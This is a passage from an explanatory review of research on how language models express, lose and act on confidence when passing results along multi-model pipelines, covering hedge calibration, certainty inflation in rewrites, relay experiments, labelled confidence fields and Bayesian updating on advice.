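The phrases kept their order much better in this study, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 for most models. Much of that correlation came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences, because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as a phrase. Without the "no hedge" category, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it stayed at 0.78 for Qwen3-1.7B. For many models, the presence of a hedge is a more dependable signal than the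 choice of hedge. A later stage of the pipeline could therefore check all hedged answers first, without distinguishing "probably" from "perhaps".

Phrase scores may transfer better between models than between tasks. When Duan and colleagues fitted phrase scores to one model's answers and applied them to another's, the AUROC stayed between 0.60 and 0.72. They tested this only on SciQ, so a developer might be able to keep the phrase table for a while after replacing the sending model, but should not rely on it for a new kind of question, even with the same model.

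### Hedges and percentages on the same questions

Tao and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison in September 2025. They measured accuracy and scored hedges by human norms, using a small model they had trained on human ratings, which they call a mapper. Because the mapper reads whole sentences, it can handle wording such as "if memory serves", which a fixed list of phrases might miss. Scoring the answers to SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, took about 1.3 seconds on a local machine, compared with roughly ten minutes through OpenAI's models, so a developer could add such a mapper at a handoff with little delay.

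One prompt told the models to hedge when uncertain, and another asked for a confidence number. The table shows some of the results on SimpleQA.

| Model | Calibration error, hedges | Calibration error, percentages | AUROC, hedges | AUROC, percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
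| GPT-5 mini | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Average of all 11 models | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The researchers also ran some of the models on two easier datasets. Across all 18 combinations of model and dataset, hedges were better calibrated than percentages in 15, but percentages had the higher AUROC in 11.

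The better calibration of hedging words is a smaller advantage than it looks. GPT-5 mini answered only about 20% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. When a model is wrong that often, most confidence scores are too high, so whichever format produces lower scores will look better calibrated. People give "I believe it was 1931" a middling score, while a model asked for a number tends to write 90% or 95%. Rescaling can correct scores that are too high, but it can't improve discrimination, on which the two formats were about equal on average.

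The average also hides large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4's percentages were no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, while its hedges did this well. GPT-5 showed the reverse. Refusals may explain part of this, because Tao and colleagues counted a refusal as zero confidence in the AUROC but left refusals out of the calibration error. A prompt that encourages hedging may also encourage refusals, and a model that refuses questions it would have answered wrongly can get a higher AUROC even if its hedges are poorly chosen. A developer would have to test both formats on the model they plan to use.

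### Which format is more faithful?

Eikema and colleagues compared words and numbers in October 2025, but they measured faithfulness, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its internal confidence, rather than accuracy. They trained the open model OLMo2 13B to add one of nine phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", to reflect its internal confidence. To calculate the score, they sorted answers into ten groups by internal confidence, averaged the faithfulness within each group, and then averaged the groups. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5, and a perfectly faithful model scores 1.

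| Version of the model | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, asked to hedge | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Trained to use phrases | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Trained to give a number | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The numeric version was slightly more faithful, by 0.01 to 0.03. However, an added component computes its number directly from the model's internal representation of the question and answer, so the model never writes a percentage. The result therefore doesn't show that a written "70%" is more faithful than "likely".

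Rounding alone could explain the gap. Each of the nine phrases covers a range of 10 to 15 percentage points, which introduces an average error of about 0.03 even when the model always picks the right phrase. Another reason, Eikema and colleagues suggest, is that a judge model had to interpret the phrases but not the numbers.

Hedging words that faithfully reflect a model's uncertainty can still mislead a downstream model. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works, the trained model called its own answer "impossible" 34% of the time and "almost impossible" another 20%. In one typical case, the question was who directed a film, and the model answered that it was "unlikely" that a certain man had directed it. These phrases correctly signal that the model's answers rarely agree with each other. But a downstream model that reads "It is impossible that the factory opened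 in 1931" would reasonably conclude that the first model had evidence against 1931, when it had only guessed. Putting "Confidence: 5%" next to the answer would be less misleading.

### Stating certainty without enough evidence

In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (August 2026), Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi compared hedges, abstention and confidence scores in one small model, Qwen3-4B. They measured whether the model's certainty fitted the evidence in a short story, which is neither accuracy in the usual sense nor faithfulness. In one story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one, so it might be in the blue box but isn't certain to be. In another version, it isn't in the red box either, so it must be in the blue one.

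Across 300 stories without a definite answer, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence in words, 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Only a rating of 5 counted as certain.

The wording of the numeric task may have contributed to the gap. The model had to rate its confidence in the answer to a yes-or-no question without first writing an answer. It could therefore write 5 because it was fully confident that the story doesn't settle the question. Writing a sentence about the pencil with "is" or "might be" avoids this ambiguity.

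The researchers then looked for a cause inside the model. They identified 20 features, internal components that push the model toward words such as "might". Strengthening these features while the model answered corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain answers. It also corrected 30 of 82 errors in the abstention task, but only 1 of 241 in the numeric task, where the model already gave "5" an average probability of 95%.

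Hedging words and abstention therefore seem to depend partly on the same internal signal of doubt, which had almost no effect on the numeric scores. If larger models work the same way, a pipeline that asks only for a number might miss doubt that the model would have expressed in words. But the experiment used only one model, which had 4 billion parameters and its reasoning mode off. GPT-5's percentages also separated right from wrong answers much better than its hedges did.

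### Why models rarely hedge unless asked

Models often leave out hedges that would help readers tell correct answers from wrong ones. When Tao and colleagues asked the 11 models questions without mentioning uncertainty, the wording of the answers had an average AUROC of 0.55 on SimpleQA, barely above chance. Telling the models to hedge raised the average to 0.67.

An influential explanation comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) by Kaitlyn Zhou, Jena Hwang and colleagues. Developers train chat models on human preferences between answers, often through a reward model that predicts those preferences. Zhou and colleagues found that raters and reward models penalized hedged answers. A model trained this way would learn to sound certain even when it was uncertain.

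Later results fit the idea that models leave out hedges by default, but they don't establish why. Mazzaccara and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, many shared features support confident wording, while uncertain wording depends on a small group of features that has to override them. This describes the trained model but doesn't show which stage of training produced the imbalance. Liu and colleagues found that base models, which have no assistant training, produced fewer hedging phrases than the assistant versions. This may not count against assistant training as the cause, because the prompt asked for a hedge and base models are worse at following instructions.

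Further training can make a model's hedging track its accuracy better, even when the prompt doesn't ask for hedges. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 hedged answers to 200 questions. Without a request to hedge in the prompt, the model's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on Natural Questions, a dataset outside that training. On SimpleQA it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, less than the 0.66 that the original model reached when the prompt asked for hedges.

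### Rewriting an answer to carry a calibrated score

A developer can also correct a model's wording after it answers, without changing the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how confident an answer sounds, adjusts that estimate to match the model's accuracy, and has another model rewrite the answer with a suitable hedge.

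Since readers disagree about hedges, the system describes the confidence of a sentence by a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean μ = α / (α + β) is the confidence that readers perceive on average, and a larger sum α + β means that they agree more closely. The system corrects the mean with two numbers, w and b, which it learns from questions with known answers:

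μ′ = σ(w · logit(μ) + b), where logit(μ) = log(μ / (1 − μ))

Suppose readers take "The factory almost certainly opened in 1931" to express 90% confidence (α = 9, β = 1), but the model is right only 70% of the time when it sounds this confident. With w = 1 and b = −1.35, the formula turns 0.9 into 0.7. The system keeps α + β at 10, so α becomes 7 and β becomes 3. It then searches a list of hedges for those whose distributions are closest to this new one, and the rewriting model might produce "The factory probably opened in 1931".

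Yeh and colleagues measured accuracy, although they call one of their two measures "faithfulness". It compares the perceived confidence with whether the answer is right, not with the model's internal confidence. The measure treats the outcome as one new observation, adds 1 to α for a right answer or to β for a wrong one, and calculates how far the distribution moves:

divergence = (α + β) × KL(new distribution ‖ old distribution)

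KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. In the example, the rewrite lowers the score of a wrong answer from 3.7 to 1.1 and raises the score of a right answer from 0.05 to 0.21, a small penalty for the extra caution. With 70% of the answers right, the average falls from 1.16 to 0.47.

In tests with five open models and three question-answering datasets, the system improved this measure by up to 66% and calibration by up to 58%. Both figures are best cases, from questions in the same dataset that the developer used to fit the correction. Language models were used in place of readers to judge how confident a sentence sounded and to build the list of hedges, so the results depend on how closely the models' judgments match those of the eventual reader.

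The correction also works with token probabilities or with agreement between repeated answers, so a developer can start from whichever signal best tracks accuracy and use words only to express it. In a pipeline, the corrected number exists before a model puts it into words, so passing the number on directly would save a model call and avoid the error introduced by converting it to words and back.

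## What happens to hedges and figures when models rewrite a text in turn?

A hedge that matches a model's accuracy is useful at the last stage of a pipeline only if the stages in between keep it. Models often change how certain a sentence sounds when they paraphrase it, and most increase the certainty more often than they reduce it. When a model condenses a text before passing it on, hedges are among the first details it drops, and percentages soon follow. Stating uncertainty in a labelled field makes it more likely to be kept, but models still drop much of it when space is tight.

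### Rewriting a single sentence

A rewrite that drops the "probably" from "The factory probably opened in 1931" sounds more certain than its source. This is *certainty inflation*.

To measure how often it happens, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The models paraphrased each finding and also rewrote it as a sentence for *The New York Times*. They paraphrased each X-ray sentence and also simplified it for a patient. If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1, the change is

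δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero.

The researchers estimated δ by comparing the two texts directly, because classifiers that score one text at a time barely respond to such changes. One classifier gave a finding 0.997 with the verb "suggested" and 0.999 with "strongly support". GPT-5.4 mini was given both texts but was not told which was the original, and it chose one of five options, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It judged every pair in both orders, and the result counted as a tie if it favored a different text each time. The table shows the share of rewrites in which it found a change.

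| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama each raised and lowered it about equally often in science. In the X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often.

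News style accounts for some of the inflation. Claude and Gemini changed a paper's statement that studies "provide evidence" for a treatment to say that researchers "have discovered" it, while GPT-5.4 nano kept the original phrase. Journalists also exaggerate findings, but the same judge found a change in only 24% of human-written news versions of these findings. This comparison is loose because the journalists had different information and aims.

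Shortening also contributes to the increase in certainty, since cutting a hedge saves words. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But among news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models still raised the certainty in 45% to 55% of cases.

A model might also strengthen the claims it agrees with, just as its opinion affects how it reads a hedge. Belem and colleagues tested this on the scientific findings and found almost no correlation (about −0.1) between a model's agreement with a claim and the change in certainty. They did not test another possible cause, training on human preferences.

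### How much the judge can tell

To check the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, 129 people compared 240 of the pairs. They often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, while a typical person's answers had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge is therefore at least as good as one more human reader.

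The high rates in the table include slight changes. If only the verdicts "clearly more certain" and "clearly less certain" count, the rate for news rewrites falls to between 4.3% and 15.6%, depending on the model. Four of the five models still raised certainty 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they lowered it.

Some of the slight changes may be false alarms. In an early test with a different prompt, GPT-5.4 mini reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain. A similar error rate in the main experiment could explain all of the lowest figure in the table, 12.5%, but only a small part of the highest. In nine of the 13 false alarms, the judge reported an increase in certainty, so it may also exaggerate inflation a little, though 13 cases are too few to tell.

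A separate classifier found fewer changes overall, but nearly all of those in the X-ray paraphrases were toward greater certainty. It labeled 12.8% of Claude Haiku's rewrites as more certain and 0.2% as less certain. Most of the changes it found in Llama's rewrites were also toward greater certainty, which contradicts the judge's results.

### Five rewrites in a row

In a pipeline, a later stage may rewrite text that an earlier one has rewritten. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original. Most of the change in the science sentences came with the first paraphrase, but in the X-ray sentences the share that had become more certain kept growing. For Claude Haiku, it rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. The share that had become less certain hardly changed and stayed below 15% for every model except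 Llama.

The share of inflated sentences grows more slowly than it would if each pass carried an independent risk. If each pass had a 20% chance of inflating a sentence and no later pass reversed the change, 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the sentences would be inflated after five passes. Some sentences are apparently more prone to inflation than others, and the first pass changes many of them.

In the X-ray chains of the two models that the researchers examined in detail, sentences that had become more certain rarely went back, while those that had become less certain were more likely to switch direction. One chain began with the statement that there "could be" tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs). This became "may be present" and then "are present". Each rewrite can look acceptable next to the one before it, so a developer who wants to catch the drift should compare the latest version with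 the original.

The X-ray sentences contained 4.84 hedges and similar markers per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. This gave the models more wording to weaken step by step, which may be why the inflation continued for longer. The two kinds of text also differ in other ways, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these differences.

### Larger models and better instructions

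Larger models also change the certainty of a text. The table shows results for the most capable model that Belem and colleagues tested from each of three companies, on rewriting news and paraphrasing X-ray reports.

| Model | News style, more certain | News style, less certain | X-ray, more certain | X-ray, less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
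| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

In news style, Claude Opus changed the certainty of 56% of the findings, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku. On X-ray sentences, the two changed certainty at almost the same rate. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 nano in news style, although its errors mostly made findings sound more cautious. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger model will solve the problem, or predict the direction of the error without testing the task.

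Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable wording, increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by adding inflation. Developers often use this setting to make a pipeline's output repeatable.

The researchers also added instructions to the prompt one at a time, first to preserve the meaning, then not to hallucinate, and finally to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average rate of distortion in science fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites. With only the first two, rewrites still became more certain more often than less certain. The third removed most of this imbalance, with 19.4% of paraphrases becoming more certain and 20.7% less certain.

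Balanced errors are an improvement for someone averaging over many claims, but they are little help to a stage that has to decide whether to recheck one date, because about 40% of the rewrites still express a different certainty from their source. Belem and colleagues suggest having a model compare each rewrite with its source and reject those that don't match, but did not test this.

Most handoffs are longer than a sentence. When the five models paraphrased or summarized whole abstracts, 15% to 25% of the claims changed in certainty, a smaller share than for single sentences. But the models raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. These ratios are less reliable because no human readers checked the judge on the longer texts.

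### A hundred handoffs

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran a relay experiment that is closer to how agents pass on results. They told a model that it had received a text from an AI agent and should share the important parts with the next agent. They repeated this for 100 steps, always with Gemini 3 Flash and the same instruction, and ran each chain 100 times. In a final call, a model wrote a version for a human reader.

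One source text was a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 details, of which an average of 8.8 remained after 100 steps. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The text shrank to about 50 words. The half-life of a detail, meaning the number of steps until only half the chains still contained it, depended strongly on its type. It was one step for hedges and between one and three for percentages, quotations and durations. Sums of money had a half-life of more than 100 steps, and the city's name remained in every chain. The final model call, made for the human reader, restored almost none of the lost details.

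Since the losses come early, they matter even for a pipeline with three or four stages. But the evidence on hedges is thin. The researchers tracked only two, "likely to increase" and "acknowledged concerns", in a single article, and the second doesn't express a degree of likelihood. The percentages were facts in the story, such as the 11% of residents who were undecided, not confidence scores. A model that leaves out a minor survey result might still keep "Confidence: 70%" next to its main claim.

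A figure can also stay in the text while its meaning changes. In the original article, a councilman who had voted against the plan called the timeline unrealistic and said the budget was likely to increase. He pointed to a 2019 parks project that had gone 40% over budget. The version for human readers warned of a "high probability" of delays and of "potential budget overruns of up to 40%". It no longer attributed the opinion to a critic, and it turned the other project's overrun into a forecast for this one. Checking that "40%" still appeared in the text would not have caught either change. Similarly, the 70% in the factory example applied only to the year but could end up attached to the whole report.

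### Ten degrees of assertiveness

Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, which ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. A language model rated their assertiveness from 0 to 10, and the originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, all ten averaged close to 4.4. The most hedged texts had gained up to 1.8 points, and the most assertive had lost up to 2.6.

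A downstream model would have learned very little from the final versions about how certain the source had been. The five texts that started out more assertive still scored higher at the end than the other five, but only by 0.25 points, or 0.45 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62 for telling the two groups apart, compared with close to 1 for the original texts.

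The texts shown to human readers suggest that the claims changed along with the tone. One hedged original called any link between sweeteners and weight "merely hypothetical", but its relayed version said recent research suggests that sweeteners may disappoint people who want to lose weight, because those people eat more later in the day. The relayed version had replaced doubt about an effect with a finding against it and an explanation. One assertive original called weight loss certain, but its relayed version said only that people use sweeteners to help manage their weight, which is true whether or not sweeteners work.

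### What human readers made of the relayed texts

The researchers recruited about 200 people for each kind of text and showed them either the originals or the relayed versions. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Only 2% of the relayed version's readers knew the number of new jobs, which their text no longer mentioned. The drop therefore mostly reflects what the chain deleted, not what people forgot. These readers noticed that something was missing, and rated the article lower on whether it gave them enough information to form an opinion (2.86 against 3.49 on a seven-point scale).

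The readers did not show this caution with the sweetener texts. They found the relayed versions more credible than the originals, whether the original was hedged (4.42 against 3.78) or assertive (4.31 against 3.42). They also rated the level of confidence as more appropriate, by about a point for the hedged text and three-quarters of a point for the assertive one.

This result means that a person at the end of a pipeline may find a text trustworthy even though it has lost its original degree of certainty, and so have no reason to ask how certain the original was. It doesn't show that people prefer text without doubt, because both originals were deliberately extreme. A reader could reasonably distrust an author who writes "perhaps theoretically possible" or "irrefutable fact", while the relayed versions read like ordinary prose.

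### Inflation or convergence?

Belem and colleagues found that most models make texts more certain, while Ghafouri and Ferrara found that certainty moves toward the middle from both sides. The results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose each rewrite moves a text's certainty s part of the way toward a level m that is typical of the model and the task:

s′ = s + k(m − s), with k between 0 and 1

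A text below m becomes more certain and a text above it becomes less certain, so whether inflation or deflation is more common depends on how certain the source texts are. In the scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the most hedged sentences, and the models lowered it for 20% to 50% of the most confident ones. This also looks like convergence, with a stronger effect on the hedged sentences.

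The level m would have to vary with the task. Models tend to use verbs such as "discovered" when asked for a newspaper sentence, but write a short neutral note when asked to share the important parts. Even with a varying m, the formula is too simple for some models, because Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite also raised the certainty of about 20% of the findings that were already among the most confident.

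The two studies also measured different things. Belem and colleagues compared two statements of the same finding. Ghafouri and Ferrara scored the tone of whatever text was left after the rewrites, so a bold claim that turned into a bland one counted as a loss of assertiveness.

The chain lengths don't overlap either. Belem and colleagues stopped after five steps, and Ghafouri and Ferrara first measured assertiveness after ten. Most pipelines are closer to five steps than to 100, but the relay's instruction resembles a real handoff more than a paraphrase request does. Both studies found that hedged sources shifted toward more certainty, which is the important case when an upstream model has doubts.

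### Does a labelled field survive?

Neither study put the confidence in a separate field, but Kwon (2026) did in *Explicit, Not Longer*, which tested notes that an AI agent stores in memory and rereads later. Memory systems compress such notes, much as an intermediate stage summarizes a result. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two versions with the same content. One version gave the source and certainty in labelled fields, with values such as "hedged", "rumor" or "unverified". The other put them in a bracketed aside, such as "(unconfirmed)".

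A model then had to compress eight notes into 25 words or, in a harder condition, 12. A separate call, which saw only the compressed text, reported whether the claim appeared as a fact, appeared with a qualification, or was left out. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the qualification survived in 30.3% of cases with fields and 14.4% with asides. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it survived in 56.1% and 40.8%. With Haiku, the qualification survived more often with fields for 37 of the 60 claims, more often with asides for 2, and equally often for the rest.

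The table shows what happened to the claims with Haiku and the 25-word limit.

| What the compressed text contained | Labelled field | Bracketed aside |
|---|---|---|
| The claim with its qualification | 44% | 21% |
| The claim as a plain fact | 11% | 28% |
| No trace of the claim | 45% | 52% |

The most harmful outcome is probably a qualified claim that reappears as plain fact, because the next stage has no sign that anything is missing. Of the claims that survived, 20% had lost their qualification with fields and 57% with asides.

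The labels themselves seem to help the qualification survive. They improved survival by 9.7 points on one model and 12.8 on the other, while making the aside longer did not help. Writing the qualification as a full sentence added 12.5 points on one model and almost nothing on the other. Under looser length limits, the strongest model kept the qualification every time in both forms, so the format matters mainly when a model has to cut text.

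Restoring a lost hedge later may not work. In a small pilot, Kwon had a model restore missing qualifications, and it did so in eight of ten notes. In four notes it added a bracketed aside, and the next compression removed all four. In the other four it added a labelled line, and three of these survived, but none of the final answers changed.

Kwon's fields used words to describe the standing of a source, not a model's confidence in its own answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how rewriting would affect "Confidence: 70%", or what happens to a label after several compressions. A developer can keep a number unchanged by having software copy it past the rewriting stage, but the rewrite may change the claim the number belongs to. The format also needs a place to record uncertainty because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a field that holds only a value hides any doubt about whether the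 value is correct.

Even a label that survives rewriting may have no effect. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a study of agent memory, reports that agents ignored a passive tag on a stored claim and acted on how confidently the claim was worded.

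## Do receiving models act on the confidence they are given?

Confidence that is passed on intact is useful only if the receiving model changes its answer or actions because of it. Models generally respond to stated confidence, even without training to do so, but often too strongly or too weakly. Their response also depends on details that shouldn't matter, such as whether they can see their own earlier answers.

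### What an 80% report is worth

Suppose the third model in the factory example has narrowed the opening date to 1931 or 1934 and gives 1931 a probability of 30%. The second model then reports 1931, and its reports are right 80% of the time, whichever date is true. By Bayes' rule, the third model should now believe

P(1931 | report) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63

The 0.24 is the chance that 1931 is true and the report correctly gives it. The other term in the denominator, 0.2 × 0.7, is the chance that 1934 is true and the report wrongly gives 1931. The rule is simpler in odds. For a report that is right with probability r,

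new odds = old odds × r / (1 − r)

A report with 80% confidence multiplies the odds by 4, and one with 95% confidence multiplies them by 19. A report with 50% confidence leaves the odds unchanged, because with only two candidates it is no better than a coin toss.

| Receiver's own probability for 1931 | After a 50% report | After an 80% report | After a 95% report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 31% | 68% |
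| 30% | 30% | 63% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 70% | 70% | 90% | 98% |

Here r is the fraction of such reports that are right. If a sender's "95%" reports are right 80% of the time, each should multiply the odds by 4, not by the 19 that 95% would imply.

The formula also assumes that the report is independent of what the receiver already knows. Two independent 80% reports raise a probability of 50% to 94%. If both senders read the same newspaper article, the second report adds little, and the probability should stay close to 80%. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) combined the confidence of pairs of models by adding log-odds, which is equivalent to multiplying odds. The result was overconfident because the models' signals were correlated. Discounting for this correlation made the combined confidence much more reliable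 without changing the answers.

### Adding only the uncertainty

To test whether a receiving model uses confidence, a researcher has to keep the rest of the handoff the same. Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh did this in November 2026 in *Tell Me How Sure You Are*. The receiving model couldn't see the images and had to classify each one from a list of its features. One prompt contained only the list, and the other added the source's confidence in each feature.

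For photos of birds, people listed the features and marked each one "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". For photos of places, such as a park or a coffee shop, a vision model scored how well each feature matched the image. For skin lesions, seven small classifiers each tested for one suspicious sign and output a result with a probability. The table shows by how many points adding the confidence raised macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights every class equally and runs from 0 to 100.

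| Task | Form of the confidence | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 7 species | Words | +6.0 | +4.6 | +7.4 |
| Birds, 8 species | Words | +4.9 | +2.6 | +7.8 |
| Birds, 9 species | Words | +2.0 | +4.4 | +4.5 |
| Places | Image-matching scores | +5.9 | +6.7 | +26.2 |
| Skin lesions | Classifier probabilities | +2.9 | +0.3 | +9.1 |

All three models did better in every task when given the confidence. The table can't show whether words or numbers work better, because the tasks and the quality of the evidence also differ. The test on places used only 80 images, so one image changes the result by about a point.

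The scores seem to help by limiting the harm from weak evidence. When the list for each place grew from three features to ten, 18 correct answers across the three models became wrong. With scores next to the features, only seven did.

As a control, the researchers attached the same scores to the wrong features. All the lists in this test were in random order. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

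| Model | No scores | Scores on the wrong features | Scores on the right features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit disappears when the scores are attached to the wrong features, so the models use them to weigh individual pieces of evidence. But Phi and Qwen still did 7 to 8 points better with these mismatched scores than with no scores. Perhaps any set of scores makes a model less likely to treat every feature as certain.

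The order of the evidence also matters. The main test on places apparently listed the best-matching features first. Llama and Phi reached 0.86 and 0.82 in that test without any scores, well above their results when the features had correct scores but were in random order. For these two models, sorting the evidence by reliability helped more than labelling it. Doing both gave the best results, 0.92 for Llama and 0.88 for Phi.

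For two other models, which could see the images, the confidence labels on the bird features changed the result by −0.1 to +2.1 points. A receiver that can check the source itself has less need of the sender's confidence, but in a pipeline the receiver often has only the sender's summary.

A receiver may use upstream doubt without reflecting it in its own confidence. On the skin lesions, the added probabilities sometimes led Llama to correct a wrong answer, but its own uncertainty fell in only about half of these cases and rose slightly on average. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty are not directly linked. A later stage given only the receiver's confidence could therefore miss doubt that the receiver had taken into account.

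### How far models move after advice

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared models with Bayes' rule to test whether they updated by the right amount, which better answers alone don't show. In the main test, Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city. It then saw an answer attributed to another model, along with that model's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could set both. In half of the conditions, they hid Gemma's first answer by replacing it with "xx". They measured Gemma's confidence with a calibrated readout.

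Gemma switched answers more often when the adviser was more accurate, as it should. But when it couldn't see its first answer, it switched 85% of the time when the adviser disagreed. By Bayes' rule, a model should switch only if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this threshold with the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time.

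| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switch if own confidence is below | Gemma's actual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma treated an adviser with 60% accuracy as if it were right 92% of the time. The first row shows the clearest error, because an adviser with 50% accuracy is only guessing. Some of the switching was noise, since Gemma also changed hidden answers when it got no advice.

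On average, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. For example, if a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should drop to 63% and it should keep its answer. If its confidence moves 2.6 times as far, it drops to about 36% and the model switches.

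When Gemma could see its first answer, it switched only 39% of the time after contrary advice. Seeing the answer made it overconfident, by 21 points when it received no advice. When the answer was hidden, contrary advice left Gemma's confidence in it 30 points too low. These two errors partly cancelled when Gemma saw its answer and then received contrary advice, leaving its confidence 9 points too high.

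When Gemma was shown a wrong answer as its own in an easy task about even numbers, it changed that answer about 75% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see their first answer, and GPT-4o gave too much weight to contrary advice. DeepSeek 7B didn't follow advice at all. These models are all old now, and newer ones may behave differently.

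A pipeline stage that hasn't yet given an answer probably resembles the hidden condition, so it would defer too much to the stage before it. A stage that reviews its own earlier answer would defer less. A developer can therefore change how much a model defers to its input by including or leaving out the model's previous answer, without changing the stated confidence.

### Fact or hearsay

A handoff can present an upstream result as a fact or attribute it to the stage that produced it. Jhang tested this difference in October 2026, in the same experiments that compared single with multiple estimates. Each model estimated how likely a statement about a described scene was to be true, then received another sentence that human annotators had labelled as making the statement more or less likely. That sentence began with "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

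When the sentence was stated as fact, all 15 setups moved in the labelled direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. Attributing it to "someone" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of them. In the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, it changed the movement by less than a point.

Attributing the remark to an anonymous speaker reduced GPT-6.1's average movement from about 25 points to 20. One would expect this reduction if GPT-6.1 assumed that the speaker was right about 80% of the time and that a false remark should change nothing. With the attribution, GPT-6.1 also moved in the wrong direction more often, in 12% of cases instead of 9%. Jhang makes no claim about whether the movements were too large or too small, because the annotators had labelled only their direction.

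The large commercial models discounted hearsay more when it cast doubt on a statement than when it supported one. When the sentence was hearsay, GPT-6.1's average movement fell from 25 to 17 points for sentences that made the statement less likely, and from 26 to 23 for those that made it more likely. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same pattern. Jhang noticed these differences only after seeing the results and didn't test them formally. If they hold up, a warning that a pipeline attributes to an earlier stage will lose more of its effect than an endorsement attributed the same way.

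### Another model's percentage

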